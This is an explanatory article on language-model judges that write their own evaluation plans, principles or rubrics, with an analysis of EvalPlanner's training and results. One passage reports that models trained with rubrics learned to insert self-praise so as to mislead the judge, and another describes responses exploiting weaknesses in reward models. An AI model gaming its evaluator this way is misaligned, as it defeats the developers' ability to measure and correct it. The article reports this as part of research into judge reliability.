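# Judges that write their own evaluation plans, principles or rubrics

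## Language models as judges

Using a large language model (LLM) to grade another model's writing is called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge receives an instruction and one or more responses, often writes out its reasons, and then gives a score or picks the better response. Since 2025, several research groups have trained judges to first write their own criteria, a general term for evaluation plans, principles and rubrics. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvalPlanner, which writes an evaluation plan and then carries it out. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed self-principled critique tuning, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a judge to write principles. Both papers took most of their vocabulary, training methods and tests from earlier work on judges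 that followed fixed instructions.

### Why models do the judging

A program can check the final answer to a sum or run a piece of code against tests, but it cannot check a travel blog post that way, because open-ended requests have no single reference answer. Older automatic measures, which count the overlap between a response and a reference text, do badly on such requests. People can judge the responses, but this is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested GPT-4 as a substitute for human raters. GPT-4 agreed with the raters in over 80% of cases, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

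That result covers general chatbot questions and a model from 2023, and agreement with human raters is a good measure of a judge only when the raters are reliable. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out that crowdsourced raters working under time limits struggle with intricate proofs and code, and may favour an answer because it is longer or sounds plausible.

Verdicts have three main uses. Evaluators use them to rank models on benchmarks. Developers use them to pick the best of a model's several responses to the same request, and as rewards for training, especially in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a model produces responses and training makes responses like the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds filtering data and monitoring autonomous agents.

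A judge's errors can do more damage when it picks one response out of many than when it scores models on a benchmark, where scattered errors partly cancel out. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had reward models choose among up to 32 responses to the same prompt. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct response, but also more likely to contain one that scores highly because of a weakness in the reward model. Many of the reward models ran into this problem on a coding benchmark. The risk is greater in training, because the model keeps adjusting to whatever earns a high score.

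### Scalar and generative reward models

A model that supplies rewards is called a reward model, and one that outputs only a number is a scalar reward model. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually build one. They copy a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the copy on preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same instruction, with a label marking the better one. Training assumes that the probability of response 1 beating response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

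Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, give an example in which a scalar reward model scored three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which presents the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A second description replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", which made it false, and scored 4.47. A longer version of the false description scored 4.66. Liu, Yao and colleagues attribute this last result to length, but the model gave no explanation with its scores.

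A generative reward model writes its evaluation in words, and a program then extracts the score or the choice from the text. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life and requests three examples. One chatbot offered three variations on "increasing the money supply", while the other described effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 wrote that the first answer was repetitive and short of clear examples, and chose the second. Hybrid models write a critique and then output a number from a separate layer.

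The bond example uses pairwise judging, in which the judge reads two responses and picks one. In pointwise judging, each response gets its own score, so the same judge might give the first answer 3 out of 10 and the second 8. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses, and comparing every pair among 32 responses takes 496 comparisons. Separate scores avoid this growth, but Zheng and colleagues warn that they can miss small differences and are likely to shift if the judge changes. "Pointwise" describes only the output, so a pointwise judge can still read all the responses together before scoring each one, as the judge of Liu, Wang and colleagues does.

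A scalar model returns the same number every time it scores a given response, while a generative model can write a different evaluation on each run. This makes it possible to combine several evaluations from a generative model.

### Three ways to train a judge

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on selected outputs. A developer takes a preference pair with a known label, samples several judgments of it from the model, discards those that reach the wrong verdict, and trains the model only on the rest.

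Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the failures too. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for ordinary chat responses, as a way to train on preferences without first building a separate reward model. It minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

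Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred text and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a text, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β controls how close the model stays to that copy. The formula has the same form as the one for scalar reward models, but with s, the scaled difference between the two log-probabilities, in place of the score. Training raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, with most weight on the pairs that the model still orders wrongly. For a judge, x contains the instruction and both responses, y_w is a judgment that reached the right verdict, and y_l is a judgment that did not.

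*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation than the related proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO uses a second model, typically of similar size, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a judge writes eight judgments of one pair of responses, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and six are right. Each right judgment then gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73, and training makes the right judgments more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight are right, they all get 0 and the judge learns nothing from the group. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers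 often sample many more outputs per prompt than in PPO because GRPO compares outputs within a group.

In this basic form of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output gets the same credit. If a judge writes poor criteria but still reaches the right verdict, training reinforces the criteria along with the verdict.

### What accuracy measures

The standard test of a judge is its accuracy on preference pairs: the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher, or picks it. Random guessing gets 50%. The measure takes no account of how large the margin was or of the reasons the judge gave, and it depends on where the labels came from. Four benchmarks recur in research on judges:

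- RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.
- RM-Bench, by Liu, Yao and colleagues, sets correct responses against subtly wrong ones and varies length and formatting, so that the wrong response sometimes has the more attractive style.
- JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues, has 350 difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, labelled by objective correctness.
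- Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, combines 16,038 human preferences from the voting site Chatbot Arena with a set of responses whose correctness a program can check.

Researchers disagree on how well such scores predict the results of using a reward model to train another model. Liu, Yao and colleagues report a strong correlation for RM-Bench. Frick and colleagues found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to RewardBench, found that its scores roughly predicted results after PPO for weak reward models, but that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good models. A difference of a few points between two decent judges is therefore weak evidence that the higher-scoring one would provide better rewards.

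### Position bias

A pairwise judge may favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested for this position bias in 2023 by showing judges two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%, and most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that using such similar answers makes the test hard.

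Newer models still show the bias, though its size and direction vary. *BayesJudge* (2026) compares three judges on SummEval, a collection of summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no overall preference for either position. Claude-Haiku-4.5 strongly favoured the second response. Its verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of those it picked the second response in both orders. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second response, but less strongly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), however, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. A correction designed for one model on one kind of material may therefore make the bias worse on another.

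Some of the reported position bias comes from how researchers read the verdict. To save computing time, some evaluation software uses only the probabilities for the judge's first token, so the judge never writes anything. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs of responses on which the judge would not have opened with a verdict. Swapping the order of the responses flipped 89.7% of the verdicts read from the first token, against 47.5% when the judge wrote its text first. The shortcut is therefore a poor way to measure bias in a judge that begins with criteria, because such a judge does not open with a verdict.

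The usual safeguard is to run every pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same response wins both times, and otherwise call a tie. Tan and colleagues are stricter and treat contradictory verdicts as errors, because they think such a judge is guessing or cannot reliably tell the responses apart. Saha and colleagues use the term "position-consistent accuracy" for the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders.

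Position-consistent scores on JudgeBench and ordinary scores on RewardBench are not on the same scale, even before allowing for the difficulty of the questions. A judge that always picks the first response gets about 50% on ordinary accuracy, if the order is random, but zero on position-consistent accuracy, which requires the right choice in both orders. A judge that chooses at random each time gets 25% on position-consistent accuracy. To reach 50% without any knowledge of quality, a judge would have to choose by some irrelevant feature that stays with the response when the order changes, such as its length.

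### One set of instructions for every task

The early judges worked from instructions that people had written in advance, and the choice of instructions made a large difference. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with the two candidate answers shown in both orders. With the default instructions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Asking it to reason step by step reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced it to 3. But a reference solution helps little in judging a blog post, because many different responses could be good.

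Researchers have tried several ways of specifying what a judge should look for. Constitutional AI (2022) used a fixed set of human-written principles, which models applied when producing safer training data. Other methods gave judges lists of criteria, scoring rubrics or verification questions. Around 2024, prompted checklists such as TICK, CheckEval and RocketEval replaced a single overall score with a series of yes-or-no questions. In some of these, a model wrote the questions for each instruction, which comes close to self-written criteria, but the model was only prompted to write the questions, not trained to write better ones.

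Judging an essay means assessing its relevance and clarity, and perhaps other qualities that readers weigh differently, while judging a mathematical proof means checking each step. Evaluation instructions that suit one will miss most of what matters in the other, and instructions general enough for both give little guidance on either. Saha and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to rewrite them by hand for each of the many kinds of task judges now face. They instead have the judge work out what a good response to each user instruction would need.

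## Plans, principles and rubrics, and what the judge has read when it writes them

Judges use three main forms to write down what a good response needs: evaluation plans, principles and rubrics. An evaluation plan is a sequence of steps for judging responses to one instruction, and it may include criteria, tests or a reference answer. A principle is a general standard, such as accuracy or clarity, that guides a written critique and a score. Principles are often weighted by importance. A rubric is a list of items that a judge can check separately. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version of the rubric, with two to ten yes-or-no questions that each cover exactly one constraint.

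### One instruction in three forms

Saha and colleagues illustrate EvalPlanner with an instruction to extract two attributes, "name" and "eatType", from a sentence about a restaurant. The sentence describes The Phoenix, a child-friendly French pub with a low customer rating, prices above 30 dollars and a riverside location. The user wants the answer in a fixed format with no analysis. Response A gives both attributes but adds the location and price range, while Response B gives only the two requested.

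EvalPlanner's plan has three steps: check that the response includes both attributes, compare their values with the text, and look for missing or extra information. A reference answer follows, with "The Phoenix" as the name and "French pub" as the eatType. Following the steps, the judge faults both responses for writing "pub" without "French", finds extra attributes in A, and picks B. The plan has no step for checking the output format, and "pub" alone is arguably the right value, since "French" may describe the food. Both responses give "pub", so this possible error did not affect the verdict.

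A set of principles for the same instruction might look like this (both this set and the rubric below are constructed for illustration):

- Following the request (50%): the response gives what the user asked for and nothing else.
- Accuracy (30%): the values agree with the text.
- Format (20%): the response keeps to the layout that the user specified.

The judge would write a critique of each response under these headings and then give scores, perhaps 5 out of 10 for A and 9 for B. The principles don't determine whether A gets a 5 or a 6.

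A rubric breaks the same requirements into questions:

1. Does the response give the name as "The Phoenix"?
2. Does it give the eatType as "pub" or "French pub"?
3. Does it leave out all other attributes?
4. Does every attribute have the form attribute[value]?
5. Is the response free of analysis?

Response A passes every item except item 3, and B passes all five. A program can add up the answers, and a reader who disagrees with the verdict can see that it depends entirely on item 3.

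The forms overlap, so the name researchers give to a judge's criteria is a poor guide to what the judge writes. One of EvalPlanner's plans, for a coding task, lists test inputs with the expected outputs. Another, for a geometry problem, contains a worked solution followed by questions about accuracy, completeness and relevance. A third, for a request for a discriminatory joke, includes a 1-to-5 rating scale and a sample refusal. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches weights to its rubric items and has the judge compare two responses on each item instead of answering yes or no. Zhang and colleagues treat "principles" and "checklists" as other names for rubrics.

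### Blind and informed criteria

Criteria are blind if their writer has read only the instruction, and informed if the writer has also read the responses. This distinction matters more than whether the criteria are a plan, principles or a rubric, because it determines whether the responses can influence the standard they are judged by. If x is the instruction, a and b are the responses and c is the set of criteria, a blind writer samples c from p(c | x) and an informed writer samples it from p(c | x, a, b).

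Saha and colleagues describe EvalPlanner with an equation in which the plan is blind:

$$p(y \mid x,a,b) = \sum_{z}\sum_{e} p(y \mid e,z,x,a,b)\; p(e \mid z,x,a,b)\; p(z \mid x)$$

Here z is the plan, e is its execution and y is the verdict, and the sums run over all the plans and executions the judge might write. The responses appear in the terms for the execution and the verdict but not in p(z | x), the term for the plan. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' equations, by contrast, the principles depend on the instruction and all the responses.

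The main argument for blind criteria is that a writer who has not seen the responses cannot choose criteria to suit one of them. Zhang and colleagues had human annotators write rubrics blind and ruled out any item that depended on a feature of a particular response. Blind criteria are also easier to reuse, because one rubric can serve for every response to a prompt. If each pair had different criteria, a response might win one comparison because it is brief and lose the next because it lacks detail.

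Criteria written without seeing the responses can still be bad. In the coding task, the instruction guarantees that the parentheses in the input are balanced, but EvalPlanner's plan includes tests that use unbalanced parentheses and require an error each time. A program that did exactly what the user asked could fail those tests. A writer who had seen no responses could easily make the same mistake.

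The argument for informed criteria is that a blind writer has to guess where the responses will differ. If it guesses wrong, both responses pass every item and the rubric cannot separate them. Jia and colleagues argue that a fixed rubric cannot anticipate which qualities will matter in a particular comparison, whereas a writer that sees both responses can focus on their differences. Informed criteria risk post-hoc rationalization, in which the model picks a favourite while reading and then writes criteria to support that choice. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces this risk but cannot remove it.

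### Three hard cases

In the first case, both responses meet the criterion. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only item gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention this and get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds that calcium carbonate is slightly soluble in acidic conditions. Rezaei and colleagues consider the first addition useful and the second unnecessary, and an informed writer could turn either into a new item. But the first addition is false, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. An item that rewarded it would score that response higher for a false claim.

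Informed criteria do better when a response does something unforeseen. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work on models that learned, during training with rubrics, to praise their own responses with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant". This praise often misleads the judge into marking the response as relevant. Someone who writes a rubric from the instruction alone has no reason to forbid it. Once developers have discovered the habit by reading responses, however, they can add a ban to every blind rubric, so they don't have to read each later pair before writing its rubric.

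Length is the hardest case for informed criteria. A judge that notices one response is much longer might write the criterion "covers the topic in depth", when it could just as well have written "avoids unnecessary detail", which sounds equally reasonable and favours the shorter response. Judging the pair in both orders does not expose a preference for length. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs in which the rejected response is at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, and a judge that invents reasons to favour length would do badly on these.

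A blind writer might also ask for depth, and the judge might still favour the longer response when applying that criterion. But the writer cannot have chosen it because of the length of either response. A partial safeguard for informed criteria is to check whether the instruction alone would justify each one. In the restaurant example, a penalty for extra attributes passes this test because the user asked for only two, while a reward for thoroughness fails it.

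### Open Rubric System: criteria for each pair

The Open Rubric System (OpenRS) uses a language model as its judge without training it further. The judge works from a fixed text, the meta-rubric, which sets out how to write criteria, which ones to put first and which failures to treat as unacceptable. Jia and colleagues started from a version written by human experts and improved it with an automated search. In each round, a second model proposed 32 edited versions, and the search kept the four that brought the judge's verdicts closest to human labels on about 2,000 pairs.

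Each new pair of responses then goes through four steps:

1. The judge lists the differences in meaning between the responses.
2. Using this list and the meta-rubric, it writes a set of criteria with weights.
3. It compares the responses on each criterion and gives a score from −2 (the first response is much worse) to 2 (much better).
4. A program outside the judge calculates the weighted average of these scores.

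If w_k is the weight of criterion k and v_k is its score, the result is

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In the restaurant example, the judge might give "only the requested attributes" a weight of 5, accuracy 3 and format 2. If A scores −2 on the first and ties with B on the others, s is (5 × −2)/10 = −1, and B wins. Tied criteria reduce the margin but cannot reverse the result. OpenRS runs each pair in both orders and records a tie if the two verdicts conflict.

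The judge sees both responses when it writes the criteria, but not which one people preferred. Some other methods do show the criteria writer this preference label. Jia and colleagues list OpenRubrics and Auto-Rubric among them, and warn that the resulting criteria can pick up quirks of the labels.

Jia and colleagues also tested how much the judge gains from seeing the responses. They used the same model, Qwen3-235B, in three versions of the system, and measured the accuracy of each on RewardBench 2 and on the Chinese part of the PPE human preferences:

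| What the judge has when it writes criteria | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction only | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| The instruction and both responses | 88.9% | 80.6% |
| The same, plus a list of differences | 90.7% | 82.3% |

Seeing the responses helped on both benchmarks, and listing the differences first helped further. The larger gain came on the Chinese preferences, which cover more than 40 kinds of request, from creative writing to medical advice. The qualities users care about are plausibly harder to predict there. However, the blind version also wrote its rubric in a separate stage, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of seeing the responses. Accuracy also cannot show why the criteria helped, because a judge that picked the better response first and then wrote criteria to justify the choice would score well too.

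The quality of the meta-rubric mattered about as much as access to the responses. When Jia and colleagues used the experts' original meta-rubric in the full system, accuracy fell to 85.4% on RewardBench 2 and 74.6% on the Chinese preferences, slightly below the version that had the improved meta-rubric but wrote its rubrics without seeing the responses.

### Online rubric elicitation: new items during training

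Rezaei and colleagues use comparisons to extend a rubric while training a model with GRPO. Each training prompt comes with a human-written rubric of weighted items, and in the set written by experts some weights are negative, to penalize errors. Before each update, a separate model, the extractor, compares the responses in eight pairs. One response in each pair comes from the current model and the other from a control model, which is either the starting model or the model from the previous step. The extractor writes new items for differences that the existing rubric does not cover. It is instructed to base every item on one of the responses and to watch for responses that exploit loopholes. About eight new items remain after it merges duplicates.

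Another model, the grader, marks each item as present or absent. The reward is the total weight of the items present divided by the total of the positive weights. In the limewater example, both responses start with a reward of 9/9. If the extractor added an item worth three points for leaving out irrelevant chemistry, their rewards would become 12/12 and 9/12, and GRPO would have a difference to learn from.

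The new items vary in quality. One prompt asks for an economical way to make a compound from glyoxal, and experts had written 20 rubric items for it. The extractor added a requirement to keep to one language throughout, which the experts had not thought of, although the extractor's instructions mentioned language switching. It also added an item about using glyoxal as the starting material, which the experts' rubric already required.

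Rezaei and colleagues measured the quality of the trained model, not the accuracy of the judge. On AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, and the benchmark reports both a raw win rate and one adjusted for length:

| Training | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
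| With items from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| With items from pairs (starting model as control) | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| With items from pairs (previous step as control) | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Rubric items written from pairs of responses gave better results on both measures than items written from single responses, which supports comparing responses when writing rubrics. But the gains are much smaller after adjusting for length, and the human-written rubrics alone brought no length-adjusted gain, so much of the raw improvement probably reflects longer responses.

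### Criteria as part of the verdict or as a separate text

Some judges write their criteria and verdict in one output, while other systems produce the criteria as a separate text that a different judge can apply. A judge that receives the instruction and responses together and answers in one output always writes informed criteria, because a language model reads its whole prompt before it starts to write. Blind criteria require a separate step, before the responses enter the prompt.

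To make EvalPlanner's first training examples, Saha and colleagues asked a model to write a plan from the instruction alone. They then gave it the responses in a second prompt and asked it to carry out the plan. The trained judge, however, writes the plan, execution and verdict in one output, and its prompt contains both responses from the start. Although it learned from plans written without the responses, the responses can still influence the new plans it writes. The equation with p(z | x) is therefore accurate for the first training examples but not necessarily for the trained judge.

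| Criteria | What the writer has read | Where the criteria appear |
|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, first training plans | Instruction | Separate text |
| Saha and colleagues, trained judge | Instruction and both responses | Same output as the verdict |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, principles | Instruction and all responses | Same output as the scores |
| Jia and colleagues, rubric for each pair | Instruction, both responses and the meta-rubric | New rubric for each pair; the meta-rubric is a separate text |
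| Rezaei and colleagues, added items | Instruction, two responses and the existing rubric | Separate text for the grader |
| Zhang and colleagues, human-written rubrics | Instruction | Separate text for any judge |

A separate text has to make sense to a judge that did not write it. When Rezaei and colleagues have a model write a complete rubric, they tell it to list the acceptable names rather than write an item such as "Names a 2010 Nobel Prize winner", because the grader might not know who won. But a separate text also lets a person correct the criteria before any judging starts, and lets researchers find out whether a wrong verdict comes from poor criteria or poor execution. Zhang and colleagues do this by replacing the model's rubric with a human one while keeping the judge and its prompts the same.

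## EvalPlanner, which writes a plan and then carries it out

Saha and colleagues released EvalPlanner in January 2025. In July they revised the paper and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They had a language model write many plans and used the verdicts to decide which evaluations the judge should learn from. They didn't give the judge example plans to imitate, because plans designed by hand can carry over the designer's biases.

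### The verdict as a sum over plans

EvalPlanner models the plan and the execution as latent variables, which means that the training data have labels only for the verdict. The equation in the previous section therefore gives the probability of a verdict y as a sum over plans z and executions e, where each term is a product of three factors.

The factor p(z | x) is the probability that the model writes a particular plan z for the instruction x. For a coding task, a good judge should give high probability to plans that include test inputs and low probability to plans about tone. The factor p(e | z, x, a, b) is the probability that the judge carries out the plan in a particular way. The same plan can lead to different executions, because the judge may overlook a sentence in a response or work out a test result wrongly. The last factor, the probability of the verdict given everything before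 it, is usually close to 0 or 1. In the restaurant example, the execution ends by choosing B, and the verdict repeats that choice.

Suppose the judge can write two plans for the restaurant instruction. It writes a plan to check for extra attributes 70% of the time, and this plan leads to B in 90% of executions. The other 30% of the time, it writes a plan to check only the values, which leads to B in 50% of executions. The probability of B is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

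In practice, the judge never calculates this sum, which would run over every text it could write. Saha and colleagues test it at a sampling temperature of 0, so it writes one plan and one execution. They use the equation mainly to make the training data, sampling several plans for each instruction and several executions for each plan.

### From instructions to labelled evaluations

The instructions come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Saha and colleagues needed a better and a worse response to each. For WildChat, they reused pairs from Self-Taught Evaluators, an earlier method in which a model alters the instruction slightly and the answer to the altered version serves as the worse response. If a user asks for a summary for children, the worse response might be a summary for investors. For MATH, a Mixtral model wrote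 several solutions to each problem, and they used those with the right final answer as the better responses and the rest as the worse ones.

This produced 17,588 pairs from WildChat and 4,141 from MATH, without human labelling. The labels reflect whether a response answers the question asked or reaches the right result. They contain little information about which of two adequate answers a reader would prefer.

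Next, a seed model, either Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote the evaluations:

1. It read the instruction alone and wrote five plans. The prompt invited it to add a step-by-step reference answer where appropriate.
2. It read the instruction, both responses and one of the plans, and carried out the plan. It did this eight times for each plan, four times in each order of the responses. The prompt told it to stick to the plan and to ignore the order and length of the responses.
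3. A program compared each verdict with the label.

Each instruction therefore has 5 × 8 = 40 evaluations. An evaluation counts as correct if its verdict is right, whatever the plan and execution contain.

DPO needs pairs of evaluations, one chosen and one rejected. For each plan and each order of the responses, Saha and colleagues pair every correct evaluation with every incorrect one. If k of the four evaluations are correct, this gives k(4 − k) pairs: four if two are correct, three if one or three are, and none if all four are correct or all four are incorrect. DPO therefore trains only on cases in which the seed model reaches both correct and incorrect verdicts with the same plan and response order. One instruction can supply at most 40 pairs.

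### Fine-tuning and two rounds of DPO

Training starts with 5,000 instructions, half from each source. For each one, Saha and colleagues pick a correct evaluation at random and fine-tune the seed model on it. They then run DPO on the pairs of evaluations for the same instructions.

The judge also learns from its fine-tuning examples to write a plan first, then carry it out and give a verdict. Its prompt in training and testing, a standard one adapted from Zheng and colleagues, doesn't mention a plan. The prompt lists general qualities, such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and instructs the judge to begin by comparing the two responses.

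A second round of DPO uses the remaining 17,000 or so instructions, roughly nine in ten of them from WildChat. Saha and colleagues use the model from the first round to generate new evaluations for these instructions, assuming that a better judge produces better training data.

### The plan cancels out of the DPO loss

In the formula that defines the training pairs, the chosen and rejected evaluations contain the same plan. This has a consequence that Saha and colleagues do not discuss. DPO compares the two evaluations through s, the scaled difference between a text's log-probability under the model being trained and under the reference copy. Let q be the judge's prompt, which contains the instruction and both responses. A language model writes from left to right, so the log-probability of a whole evaluation splits into a part for the plan and a part for what follows:

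$$\ln \pi(z,e,y \mid q) = \ln \pi(z \mid q) + \ln \pi(e,y \mid z,q)$$

Let Δ stand for the log-probability under π_θ minus the log-probability under π_ref. With the chosen evaluation marked c and the rejected one marked r, the quantity inside the DPO loss is

$$\begin{aligned} s_c - s_r &= \beta\big[\Delta(z \mid q) + \Delta(e_c,y_c \mid z,q)\big] - \beta\big[\Delta(z \mid q) + \Delta(e_r,y_r \mid z,q)\big] \\ &= \beta\big[\Delta(e_c,y_c \mid z,q) - \Delta(e_r,y_r \mid z,q)\big] \end{aligned}$$

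The plan's term, Δ(z | q), cancels because it appears in the loss once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the plan's log-probability by 2, which makes the plan about 7.4 times as likely. Both s_c and s_r go up by 0.2, and the loss stays the same. DPO therefore trains the judge as though the plan were part of the prompt, and the loss does not directly push the model to make any plan more or less likely.

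The paper's description of the training pairs differs from its formula, which pairs evaluations that share a plan. Saha and colleagues write that building pairs for all the plans teaches the model to generate better ones, and that DPO contrasts evaluations that vary in both plan and execution. The July 2025 version keeps both the description and the formula. Their code may also have paired evaluations across plans, in which case the formula is incomplete. If the formula is right, any improvement in the plans must come from something other than contrasting one plan with another.

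The most likely source is fine-tuning, whose loss does include the words of the plan. Choosing at random among the correct evaluations favours plans that lead to correct verdicts more often. Suppose an instruction has five plans, each executed eight times, and 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 of the executions are correct. The average success rate of the five plans is 50%. Of the 20 correct evaluations, 40% use the best plan, 30% the second best and none the worst, so the average success rate of a selected plan is 75%. This selection works less well when the plans differ little or when the verdicts are partly luck. It also applies only to the first 5,000 instructions, because the second round has no fine-tuning step.

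DPO can still change the plans indirectly, because the same parameters produce both plans and executions. An update that makes good executions more likely also changes the probabilities of plans, but the loss doesn't ensure that the plans improve.

Pairing a correct evaluation under one plan with an incorrect evaluation under another would keep the plans in the loss, but it would be unclear whether the plan or its execution caused the difference in outcome. If the judge guessed right under a weak plan and made an arithmetic error under a strong one, DPO would push it towards the weak plan. With a shared plan, the difference can only come from the execution, so these pairs are well suited to teaching a judge to carry out a plan. Separate pairs of plans, ranked by how many of their executions succeed, could train the planning as well.

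### Most of the training plans were informed

The trained judge departs from the equation because its prompt contains both responses, as the revised paper confirms. The second round of training does too. For each new instruction, Saha and colleagues have the judge from the first round write complete evaluations, extract the plans, and have the same judge execute each plan several times. A complete evaluation requires both responses in the prompt, so the judge wrote the plans for these 17,000 or so instructions with access to the responses. Only the plans for the first 5,000 instructions were written without them. For the second round and for every test result, p(z | x) should therefore read p(z | x, a, b).

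This does not show that the judge fits its plans to a favourite. It learned the form from blind plans, and the published examples read like general recipes that never mention a particular response. One could test for an influence by giving the trained judge plans written from the instruction alone and measuring how much its accuracy changes. Saha and colleagues measure the accuracy of complete evaluations only, which cannot separate the quality of a plan from the judge's reading of the responses. (The cancellation holds whether the plans are blind or informed, because it requires only that the two evaluations share one.)

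### Results, and how they have held up

Saha and colleagues compared EvalPlanner with its seed models and with other judges, including Skywork-Critic, which a different group built on Llama-3.1-70B with 80,000 preference pairs. They also made a benchmark, FollowBenchEval, to test judges on instructions with up to five constraints, such as a word limit combined with a required format. Each of its 205 pairs contains two responses from the same small model, which keeps their style similar, and only one of the two satisfies every constraint.

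| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (seed) | 84.0 | 64.9 | 44.4 | 50.3 |
| EvalPlanner from Llama-3.1 | 93.9 | 80.0 | 56.6 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (seed) | 85.4 | 69.5 | 52.2 | 48.6 |
| EvalPlanner from Llama-3.3 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 65.4 | 56.6 |
| Skywork-Critic | 93.3 | 74.1 | 52.2 | 57.1 |

The figures for FollowBenchEval and JudgeBench are position-consistent accuracies, and the others are ordinary accuracies.

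EvalPlanner, trained on about 22,000 synthetic pairs, had the best RewardBench score of any generative reward model at the time. It led Skywork-Critic by only 0.6 points, or about 18 of the 2,985 prompts if all count equally. Its improvement over the seed model was much larger and came almost entirely from harder chat, safety and reasoning, because the seed model already scored 97.2% on ordinary chat.

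EvalPlanner's 13-point lead over Skywork-Critic on FollowBenchEval partly reflects a difference in base models. EvalPlanner was built on Llama-3.3 and Skywork-Critic on Llama-3.1, and Llama-3.3 already scored as well as Skywork-Critic without any judge training. When both judges were built on Llama-3.1, EvalPlanner led by 4.4 points, or nine pairs. EvalPlanner's gain over the model it was trained from is better evidence for the method, at 12 to 13 points with either Llama model. Its accuracy still fell as constraints were added, from 72.3% at the lowest level to 57.6% at the highest for the Llama-3.3 version.

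RM-Bench has a hard subset, in which the wrong response has the more attractive style, and an easy subset, in which the right response does. The Llama-3.3 version of EvalPlanner scored 84.3% on the hard subset and 81.1% on the easy one, while its seed model scored 64.8% and 77.5%. Training therefore removed the seed model's bias towards attractive formatting. The trained judge's higher score on the hard subset may mean that it is now slightly biased against such formatting.

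EvalPlanner's results were weakest on JudgeBench. With the Llama-3.1 seed, training added only two correct pairs out of 350. Accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 36.7% to 50.0%, but accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 53.9% to 48.1%. A plan can include a step for checking a fact without supplying the fact, and a plan that includes a wrong reference answer may make the judgment worse. The Llama-3.3 version gained eight points overall, but its coding accuracy fell from 45.2% to 42.9%. EvalPlanner can plan tests for a coding task, but it cannot run the code and has to work out the results by reasoning.

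On PPE, training raised the Llama-3.3 version's accuracy on correctness from 65.7% to 70.2% but did not improve its accuracy on human preferences, which went from 65.9% to 65.6%. This fits the training data, whose labels depend on answering the right question and getting the right result. Of these tests, the human preferences are closest to the open-ended requests that motivated instruction-specific plans.

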